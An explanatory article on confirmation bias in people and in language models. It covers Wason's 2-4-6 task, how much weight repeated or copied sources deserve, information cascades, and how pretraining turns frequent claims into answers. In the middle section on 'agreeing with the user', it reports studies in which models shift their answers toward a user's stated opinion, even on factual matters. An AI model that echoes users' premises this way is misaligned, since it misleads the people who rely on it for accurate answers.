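# Confirmation Bias in Language Models Trained on Human Text, and the Feedback Loops That Reinforce Existing Beliefs

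## What confirmation bias means in people and in language models

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief. It can affect how someone searches for evidence, interprets it, or weighs it against their earlier beliefs. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers now also use the term for several behaviours of language models. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing.

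When thousands of documents repeat a claim, a language model trained on human writing can give it more weight than the evidence justifies, since many of those documents may have copied one another. Some people who read the model's answers publish text of their own, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its later input, and it could strengthen a belief without anyone having found new evidence for it.

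### Wason's number task

The classic demonstration of confirmation bias in people is the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). An experimenter told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set the experimenter told them whether it followed the rule. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

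Most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of a narrower rule than the true one. One first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told that each triple fit, and announced that each number is two more than the last. All four triples fit both her rule and the true one, so she could not tell from the answers which rule was right. She needed to try a triple that broke her rule but fit the true one. After four wrong announcements she tried 1-4-9, and then gave the right rule immediately.

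Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason counted the triples that conflicted with the reasons the student had given and the triples that agreed with them. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22, and 15 of the 22 had tried no conflicting triples. The six also tested more triples before announcing a rule, averaging eight compared with fewer than four for the others. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students more often than not chose a next triple that still fitted it, and three of them announced the same rule again in different words.

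Wason designed the task so that relying only on confirming evidence would almost certainly lead to a wrong answer. This makes the demonstration clear, but it doesn't show how often relying on such evidence misleads people outside the experiment.

### When testing the expected case is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave the students' habit a more neutral name, the positive test strategy, which means testing a guess by looking at cases where you expect it to hold. This differs from avoiding refutation because a positive test can expose a mistake, depending on how the guess and the truth overlap.

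In Wason's task, every triple that fits the guess ("going up in twos") also fits the true rule ("going up"), so no positive test can fail. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would be too broad, and the positive test 1-3-5 would get a "no" and refute it. Triples outside the guess would be useless here, because any triple that doesn't go up in twos also isn't a run of consecutive even numbers. If the guess and the true rule overlap only in part, either kind of test can reveal an error. So positive testing is sure to miss the mistake only when the true rule covers everything the guess does and more.

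A tester usually does not know which of these situations holds, and Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is then the better bet. Let $p(t)$ be the share of all cases that really have the property in question and $p(h)$ the share that the guess picks out. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a case inside the guess turns out to lack the property, and $z^-$ the chance that a case outside the guess turns out to have it. From the definitions alone,

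$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{p(t)}{p(h)} + z^- \cdot \frac{1-p(h)}{p(h)}$$

If the guess is about the right size, so that $p(h) \approx p(t)$, this reduces to

$$z^+ \approx z^- \cdot \frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}$$

$z^+$ is the larger of the two whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a guess about risk factors also picks out 100 people, 80 of whom are ill. Checking one of the people picked out exposes an error one time in five. For everyone else the rate is about one in 500, because the 20 missed patients are among the remaining 9,900 people.

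Klayman and Ha think that most real hypotheses concern rare things of this sort. They support the claim with examples rather than a survey, but it is plausible enough. Wason's rule also covers something fairly rare, since only about one triple in six is increasing. The argument still fails in his task because the guess covers far fewer triples than the rule does.

They also describe a 1980 experiment in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed only the feedback in Wason's task. Instead of "yes" and "no", the experimenters used two invented labels, DAX for increasing triples and MED for all others. People in this version tried even fewer triples that they expected not to fit their guess, yet they did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests on both. Trying few triples that one expects not to fit is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning unless one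 knows how the task is built.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text and at each point adjusts the parameters to make the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure does not check whether the text is true. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) describes the usual material as largely unfiltered internet text that mixes news articles, social media posts and forum discussions.

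A model that has only been pretrained continues text and is a poor assistant. Developers therefore use preference training, in which people or automated judges rate the model's answers and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Some newer methods replace the judges with majority-vote training, which takes many answers from the model to the same question and treats the most common one as correct.

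When someone uses the model, it receives a prompt and produces a reply one token at a time. It may rely on its parameters alone, or a search system may first fetch documents and add them to the prompt. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "parametric memory" for what a model can state without documents. That memory can be wrong or out of date, which is the main reason for fetching documents, but the documents can also be wrong. A conversation does not ordinarily change the parameters while it lasts, so what a user writes affects the replies through the prompt.

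Here, a model's "belief" means a stable tendency to assert something, which leaves open whether models believe anything in the way people do. Xie and colleagues tested this stability by asking models questions without documents, having each model write out the background to its answer, and then asking again with that background as evidence. On one set of questions, GPT-4 changed its answer in 3.9% of cases, and Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model, in 16.6%. The researchers dropped those questions because they judged that the model had no firm answer to begin with. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's cognitive bias without referring to belief, as a systematic, reproducible departure from answers that one can compute to be correct.

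### Four uses of one term

Machine-learning papers apply "confirmation bias" to at least four things. In each, a claim persists or gains influence because an author, a user or the model itself has already asserted it. They otherwise have rather little in common, and they occur at different stages of a model's development and use.

**Repeating beliefs common in the training text** starts in pretraining. Du argues that if one viewpoint predominates in the text on a subject, a model will tend to reproduce it when prompted on that subject. Du's article is a perspective piece that proposes mechanisms but does not measure them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in democratic deliberation, describes a related "frequency bias", in which models disproportionately pick the more frequent wording when the choice of words carries social or ideological overtones. That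 wording then becomes even more dominant in the output than it was in the training text. The label "confirmation bias" fits this behavior only loosely, because a model that absorbs the majority view in pretraining has no earlier belief to protect.

**Testing one's own hypothesis badly** happens while a model is answering, especially when it works over many turns and chooses its own next step. Of the four uses, only this one closely matches what psychologists mean, because the model has a hypothesis and gathers or treats the available evidence about it badly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's task. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. They measured this with Wason's ratio of tests that clash with the guess to tests that agree with it, so Klayman and Ha's objection applies. Jhaveri and colleagues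 acknowledge this, but keep the ratio because the hidden rules in their task are generally broad.

Other work extends the term "confirmation bias" from gathering evidence to weighing it. Xie and colleagues use it when a model is given documents on both sides and sticks with the side that agrees with its parametric memory. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for conclusions that later facts can overturn, applies it to models that keep an answer after receiving evidence against it.

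**Agreeing with the user**, more specifically called sycophancy, occurs when a model in conversation confirms the user's belief rather than its own. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG). One user asks whether science has proven it harmful in small doses, and another asks which specific health risks science has proven it to cause. The second question presupposes that MSG is harmful, which makes a model more likely to list alleged harms and leave out the scientific consensus that MSG is safe.

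Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) state in *Confirming Our Biases?* that applying the term "confirmation bias" to models does not imply that models hold beliefs. In their prompts, a user states an opinion, such as that abortion is totally justified, and then asks either whether it is justified or whether it is unjustified. Because every opinion also appears in its opposite form, a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with the user in half of its answers. Agreement above half therefore measures the opinion's influence. Across six models, the answers shifted towards the user's framing, even on factual matters such as gravity and the angles of a triangle. Preference training probably contributes to this shift. Du suggests that a model heavily optimised to satisfy users may become less likely to challenge their premises. Next-word prediction also favours agreement, even without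 preference training, because a reply that accepts a question's premise is often the most probable continuation.

**Training on one's own guesses** is the oldest of the four and began with image recognition. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) studies networks that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. The network generates its own targets for the unlabelled pictures and then learns from them. These targets may well be wrong, and if they are weighted too heavily, the network stops learning anything new. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network itself predicted, and later work relies on this definition.

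In language models, the same problem occurs in majority-vote training, which comes after pretraining. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's responses to one problem are sampled eight times. Answer B gets three votes, D gets two, and A, C and E get one each. D is correct, but the training rewards B, which makes B more probable in the next round. Some of these errors occur because the sample is small, and they become rarer as more answers are sampled. Others persist regardless of sample size because the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds and concludes that the persistent errors are generally impossible to identify without supervision from outside the model.

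## How much agreement among sources is worth as evidence

Agreement among sources is often good evidence. So before we can say that a language model gives too much weight to frequency (how often a claim appears in text), we need a standard for how much weight frequency deserves, which we can get from probability theory.

### Weighing evidence and counting texts

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. How many times more probable is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

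$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Here $C$ is the claim and $E$ is the observation. Each independent observation has its own ratio, and the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a hundred articles assert a claim, but their writers all copied it from one study, whose result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three other articles deny the claim, and each reports a separate study whose result is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. About 97% of the articles support the claim. But a reader who starts at even odds and weighs the studies multiplies the odds by 3 once, for the copied study, and divides them by 3 three times, for the others. The resulting odds are 1 to 9, which makes the claim 10% likely.

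The hundred articles add no evidence to the study they copied if their writers would have copied it whether or not the claim was true. But suppose each writer had checked the study independently and was 3% more likely to repeat the claim if it was true than if it was false. The articles would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 19 (1.03 to the hundredth power), raising its probability to 68%. The value of repetition as evidence therefore depends on how carefully people checked the claim before repeating it.

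The same calculation gives a test for language models. A model's answer should change with one more independent study, but not with one more unchecked copy of a document. A model overweights frequency to the extent that copies change its answer more than their likelihood ratio warrants.

### Sources that share some of their errors

Most sources are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Two reporters may interview different people and still read the same press release. For numerical estimates, a simple formula covers this middle ground. Suppose $n$ sources estimate a quantity, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

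$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

When $r = 0$, $m$ equals $n$, and when $r = 1$, it is one. A hundred sources with $r = 0.5$ are worth 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more barely helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces a hundred sources to about nine. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found that, in the general case, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. In practice, $r$ is hard to find because writers often don't say where they got their information.

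### The case for following a consensus

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each member independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

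Experts should do better than 60% in their own field, and they have reasons to look for one another's mistakes. People who reject an expert consensus tend to hold incompatible theories, at most one of which can be right. If the consensus on settled questions is correct nine times in ten, someone who rejects it without information the experts lack will be wrong nine times in ten.

The nine in ten figure is only an illustration, and the real one is hard to establish because one would have to find out who was right without relying on the consensus. Measures of scientific standing don't establish it either. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* credits a group of climate scientists with 17 times the citation authority of a group of contrarians, but this is evidence about who is right only to the extent that more accurate scientists are cited more.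 A non-expert who has to bet on a scientific question without studying it should still normally bet on the consensus.

Some people see this as a point in favour of language models. The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines*, a 2025 opinion piece by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, argues that models mostly give mainstream answers on subjects such as vaccines, evolution and climate change, whereas a search engine lets people pick the result that suits them. Hausfather hopes that models will bring expertise back to the centre of public debate, but warns that developers could build models slanted towards particular views. When the mainstream view rests on a lot of independent evidence, a model that follows it does what a sensible non-expert would do.

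### How agreement can mislead

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, and keeping voters apart doesn't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann accounts for these shared circumstances. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy is limited by how often the shared circumstances point towards the truth. If the shared evidence misleads people on one question in ten and helps them on the rest, even an unlimited number of voters will get only nine in ten right. On the remaining question, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, as adding samples does in a majority vote among a model's own answers.

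Copying on the scale of the hundred articles does happen. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents that made one of these claims or were cited for it. Only about 1.5% of the cited documents contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that gave neither data nor a source for the figure, or did not contain the figure. For example, at least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations water report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

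The long trail of citations was poor evidence for both figures, but that doesn't make them false. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from the available data, the crop share (for wheat and maize) was below 40% in four-fifths of their simulations. For water, 95% of the simulations fell between 70% and 85%, so the familiar figure is roughly right, though perhaps a little low.

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every study is independent. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled readers who update correctly on each published result but don't know that journals and authors hold back negative ones. In one of their examples, tests have a 5% chance of a false positive and a 40% chance of a false negative. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, and each negative result divides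 them by about 2.4.

Suppose 200 teams test a false claim. About ten get a positive result by chance and 190 get a negative one. If all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones are published, readers see ten papers for the claim and 19 against. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of roughly 4,500 to 1 in favour of the claim, although most of the published papers contradict it. A reader who knew that most negative results went unpublished would reject the claim, because a true claim would have produced about 15 positive papers for every negative one.

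A filter this strong is realistic. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three were published as negative and five as positive after their authors had reframed them. Negative results were therefore published as negative at little more than a tenth of the rate for positive ones. In the model, with the error rates above and a strict standard of proof, a false claim is likely to become accepted fact unless this ratio is at least a fifth.

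Scientists in the same model almost always accept true claims, because the preference for positive results favours such claims. Rejection is therefore stronger evidence that a claim is false than acceptance is that it is true, at least where that preference is the main distortion. Scientists in the model also judge claims more accurately if negative results become easier to publish once a claim is widely believed. This seems to happen in some fields, because negative results are then surprising.

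Authors can filter the evidence a second time when they choose what to cite. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies about an operation for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper questioning its effectiveness received two citations.

In an **information cascade**, people choose without regard to their own information, so their choices stop adding any. This can happen even when everyone reasons well and nobody hides anything. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not, and each sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Ann follows her own clue. Bob makes the same choice as Ann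 if his clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it conflicts. Suppose both adopt. Carol should now adopt even if her own clue is unfavourable, because Ann's clue was favourable and Bob's probably was too. The next person therefore learns nothing about Carol's clue from her choice, faces the same decision she did, and also adopts, as does everyone after.

If each clue is right 60% of the time, the group in this set-up settles on the wrong choice about 37% of the time, however many people join. One person deciding alone would be wrong 40% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people deciding independently would be wrong about 2% of the time. The group does little better than one person because its members see only each other's choices. If they could also see each other's clues, the evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually get the answer right. For the same reason,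 a document that sets out its evidence is more useful to a reader than one that only states a conclusion.

A cascade is based on very little information, so a modest amount of new evidence can break it. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades among people who guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, ran longer sequences and saw cascades repeatedly collapse and form again. When a cascade switched sides, it more often moved from the wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. So a cascade does not have to end in lock-in, where contrary evidence no longer dislodges a dominant belief.

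### People also count one source several times

People overweight repetition too. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles citing four different experts, a second read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one. Every group also read one pessimistic article. On a 100-point scale, confidence in the optimistic view was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. The two-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, although participants were fairly good at recognising which experts the articles had cited.

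People might reasonably assume that journalists check their sources, which would make four articles citing one expert stronger evidence than one article. To weaken that explanation, Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students writing essays, who could not check anything. The increases were 12 and 11 points.

Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) removed the ambiguity about sources. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container from the reports of four equally reliable computers. In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Half the participants saw these numbers. The others saw the first computer's 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the other three: 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew exactly how the experimenters had produced these numbers and could have recovered the originals.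 Averaging the numbers they saw would give 9.88, because the 12 is included in all four. Their median estimate was 9.1, compared with 8 in the first group.

The same bias appeared in nine of ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann put the median participant at 0.68 on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Tripling the payment for accuracy made people work longer but did not reduce the bias. The bias essentially disappeared when there were only two computers, and most people also answered correctly after seeing the overlapping and separate reports side by side. They could do the arithmetic, but in the harder version many did not notice that they needed to correct for the overlap.

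Other experiments have found people more sensitive to whether sources are independent. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts supporting genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising only when the posts cited new experts, so people seem to discount repetition eventually, but later than they should.

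### Answers more popular than people predicted

One way to correct a misleading majority is to ask people what they expect others to say. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect to be outvoted, so "no" gets more votes than predicted.

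Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. The majority says yes in both cases, so only the size of the majority is informative. People know both percentages but not which case is real. Someone who starts from even odds and leans towards yes will predict 78% yes votes, and someone who leans towards no will predict 66%. If 60% of people vote yes, the average prediction is about 73%. Yes gets fewer votes than predicted, so the method picks no.

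Prelec and colleagues prove that the method picks the best answer given the available evidence, provided that people reason in this way and have a fair idea of how the vote would go in each case. They tested it on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits, so their predictions added little information to the vote.

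The art questions show the same double counting as the copied study. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The "surprisingly popular" method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

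The method can't recover information that nobody in the group has, and people can manipulate it by submitting false predictions. It is also hard to apply to a collection of documents, because writers seldom estimate how many others share their view.

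## How training on text turns frequent claims into answers

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, usually with cross-entropy. This score is best when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whether or not the frequent claims are true.

Take a question with two possible answers. A share $q$ of the documents that answer it give answer A, and the model gives A probability $p$. The model's average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

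$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this function is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. With more than two answers, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = H(q) + D(q \parallel p)$$

The entropy of the text, $H(q)$, doesn't depend on the model. The relative entropy, $D(q \parallel p)$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, and is zero only when they match.

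In the earlier example of a hundred articles copied from one study and three reporting separate studies, $q$ is 0.97. A model that matches this frequency has a loss of 0.13. The studies justify a probability of only 10%, but a model that gave the claim 10% would have a loss of 2.24, about 17 times as high. Training would therefore push the model towards 97%. A perfect predictor that sampled its answers from its own probabilities would give the copied claim 97% of the time. Chatbot software often favours the most probable words even more strongly, so a claim made in a large majority of the text can appear in nearly all the answers.

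Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that this can't be fixed without rethinking how such models work. He compares three statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they tend to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The second happens to be true currently. The third is also statistically true, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. He argues that all three are just patterns in text, and that the training score has no term that separates them. He is right about this, but it doesn't establish what a model learns as it gets better at prediction, and Resnik accepts that a model can describe the differences when asked.

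### Why real models do more than count

A model's prediction depends on how often each claim follows text like the prompt. If the three dissenting articles were in medical journals and the hundred copies on news sites, a perfect predictor would continue a journal-style prompt with the dissenting view and a news-style prompt with the copied one.

Style also gives clues about the author, and some kinds of author are more accurate than others. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites two 2024 studies. One linked a model's truthfulness to the "personas" it picks up in pretraining, and the other found that models trained on conflicting texts follow the more formal ones. Formality is at best a rough guide to accuracy, and developers could give models a better one by labelling training documents with their sources.

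Models also generalise. A model that has learned how to add can predict the answers to sums it has never seen, and may correctly answer a sum that is often answered wrongly in its training text. The same ability can also spread errors such as stereotypes, which are themselves generalisations.

### Frequent facts are easier to recall

The cleanest evidence on frequency comes from models whose training text is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. By the end of the training they studied, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

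Frequency is a weaker predictor of whether the model knows an individual fact. Assuming that the model knows any fact found in at least a certain number of documents was right between 60% and 84% of the time, using the best cut-off for each language. The cut-off for English was 108 documents. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in a given language, mostly because it had learned them from English text. This happened only with certain kinds of fact, typically ones involving names.

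In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to label mentions of people, places and other things in English Wikipedia, then trained models of up to a billion parameters on it. The labels let them count the passages that refer to both a fact's subject and its answer, whatever the wording. The models answered 66% of test questions about facts whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of all the questions, most of which concern rare facts.

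They then tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, the model learned frequent facts most often, but it also forgot them most often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between tests, and learned 8% of those that appeared between one and ten times. Wording may partly explain this. Among frequent facts, the model did better on those whose training passages more often named both parts of the fact outright ("Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president").

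Frequency also made facts harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it to complete the sentence "The capital of France is". Early in training, it repeated the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the data, it had become much more resistant when the original subject and answer often appeared together. This resistance is useful when the original claim is true, but a frequent falsehood would presumably be just as hard to override, since the counts don't distinguish true claims from false ones. Both studies tested only true facts, so they can't show how often that happens.

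### Common misconceptions and TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions released in 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) write in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that larger models such as GPT-3 at first scored worse than smaller ones because they were better at modelling the errors in their training text. The cross-entropy argument predicts this result.

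The pattern has since reversed. By January 2025, the highest scorers were often the most capable models, and models now come close to the human baseline on the revised version of the test, in which they choose between one right and one wrong answer. Some of the improvement came from training after pretraining. For example, OpenAI raised GPT-3's scores considerably by fine-tuning it to be more truthful.

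The scores probably overstate the progress. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only six superficial features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, and not the question. It told right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature, because the right reply to a misconception is often some form of "no". A small language model, also without the questions, had earlier reached 83%. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports signs of contamination, meaning that TruthfulQA's questions have got into training data.

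Even a perfect score would not resolve the main concern. People debunk well-known misconceptions, so the correct answers are now also common in training text. False claims that few people have challenged are a harder test.

### When right and wrong answers are equally common

Frequency and truth are usually somewhat correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Krestnikov separated them by training models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random error, while in the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

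A model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between right and wrong. So Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, added up their probabilities, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it assigns to the $n$ wrong ones. A share above 50% means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency would predict. The table gives this share for four model sizes. It also gives the result of a more common test, which measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a single wrong one.

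| Parameters | Random errors: correct share | Random errors: pairwise wins | One false rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, and a second set of problems gave almost the same figure (59.4%). When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model favoured the correct solutions. The shares favouring correct solutions were then slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

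Small models have low shares in the random-error column because they scatter probability over strings that never occurred in training, not because they favoured errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the training text, the smallest model still gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

Pairwise tests exaggerate the effect because they compare the correct solution with only one error at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and, because it can't predict which of ten errors will appear, gives each error 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any one error and wins every comparison, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score was 37.4 points above chance, while the correct solution's share of the total probability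 was only 9.0 points above chance.

Krestnikov had made this mistake too. The first version of the paper claimed that models favour truth because it compresses better, since predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it and a single rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. One experiment compared wrong solutions that followed one false rule with wrong solutions that followed either of two. Pairwise wins rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%). A second experiment used false rules that needed between one and 64 stored constants. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when the only competitor was the error in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when all possible errors counted. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now presents compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

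The correct answer's share depended on whether the model could predict the error. In models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, that share was around 55% when the wrong answer came at random from a fixed set, and around 44% when a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer. However, at 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65% when compared only with the error that the digit selected, and the lower share may partly reflect greater uncertainty in the model's arithmetic.

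One consistent false rule fared worse than the truth. In the second compression experiment, the simplest rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, and the correct share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear which false rules survive training.

Frequency had a large effect when the wrong solutions were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. A pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors had much less effect. With four of them for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

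So unrelated errors partly cancel out, as they do among Condorcet's independent voters, but errors that everyone shares do not. This part of the result is probably the most likely to carry over to ordinary beliefs. A rumour copied word for word, or an official account that hundreds of outlets repeat, looks more like the consistent rule than like random noise.

Much of the rest may not carry over. Mathematics has one right answer that follows from general rules, but on a contested question a falsehood can be simpler than the truth. Larger models may also do better than these, because a false claim about the world tends to conflict with other things in the training text, and a model that has learned those things could assign the claim a lower probability. Krestnikov's training text contained little that conflicted with the false rules. A test somewhat closer to real text used Wikipedia paragraphs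 with names replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the original. But those replacements were also consistent with one another, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### Who decides what is frequent

Developers usually remove duplicates from a model's training text and then filter out pages that seem low-quality. Removing duplicates helps with exact copies, but if a hundred journalists described the same study in their own words, most of their articles would remain.

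A classifier filtered GPT-3's training data, keeping web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and popular online articles. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was small (a doubling of local house prices added about one percentage point), and together they explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

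In a test on professional news, the filter scored articles from factually reliable and unreliable outlets about the same, so it changes how often claims appear in the training text without favouring the accurate ones.

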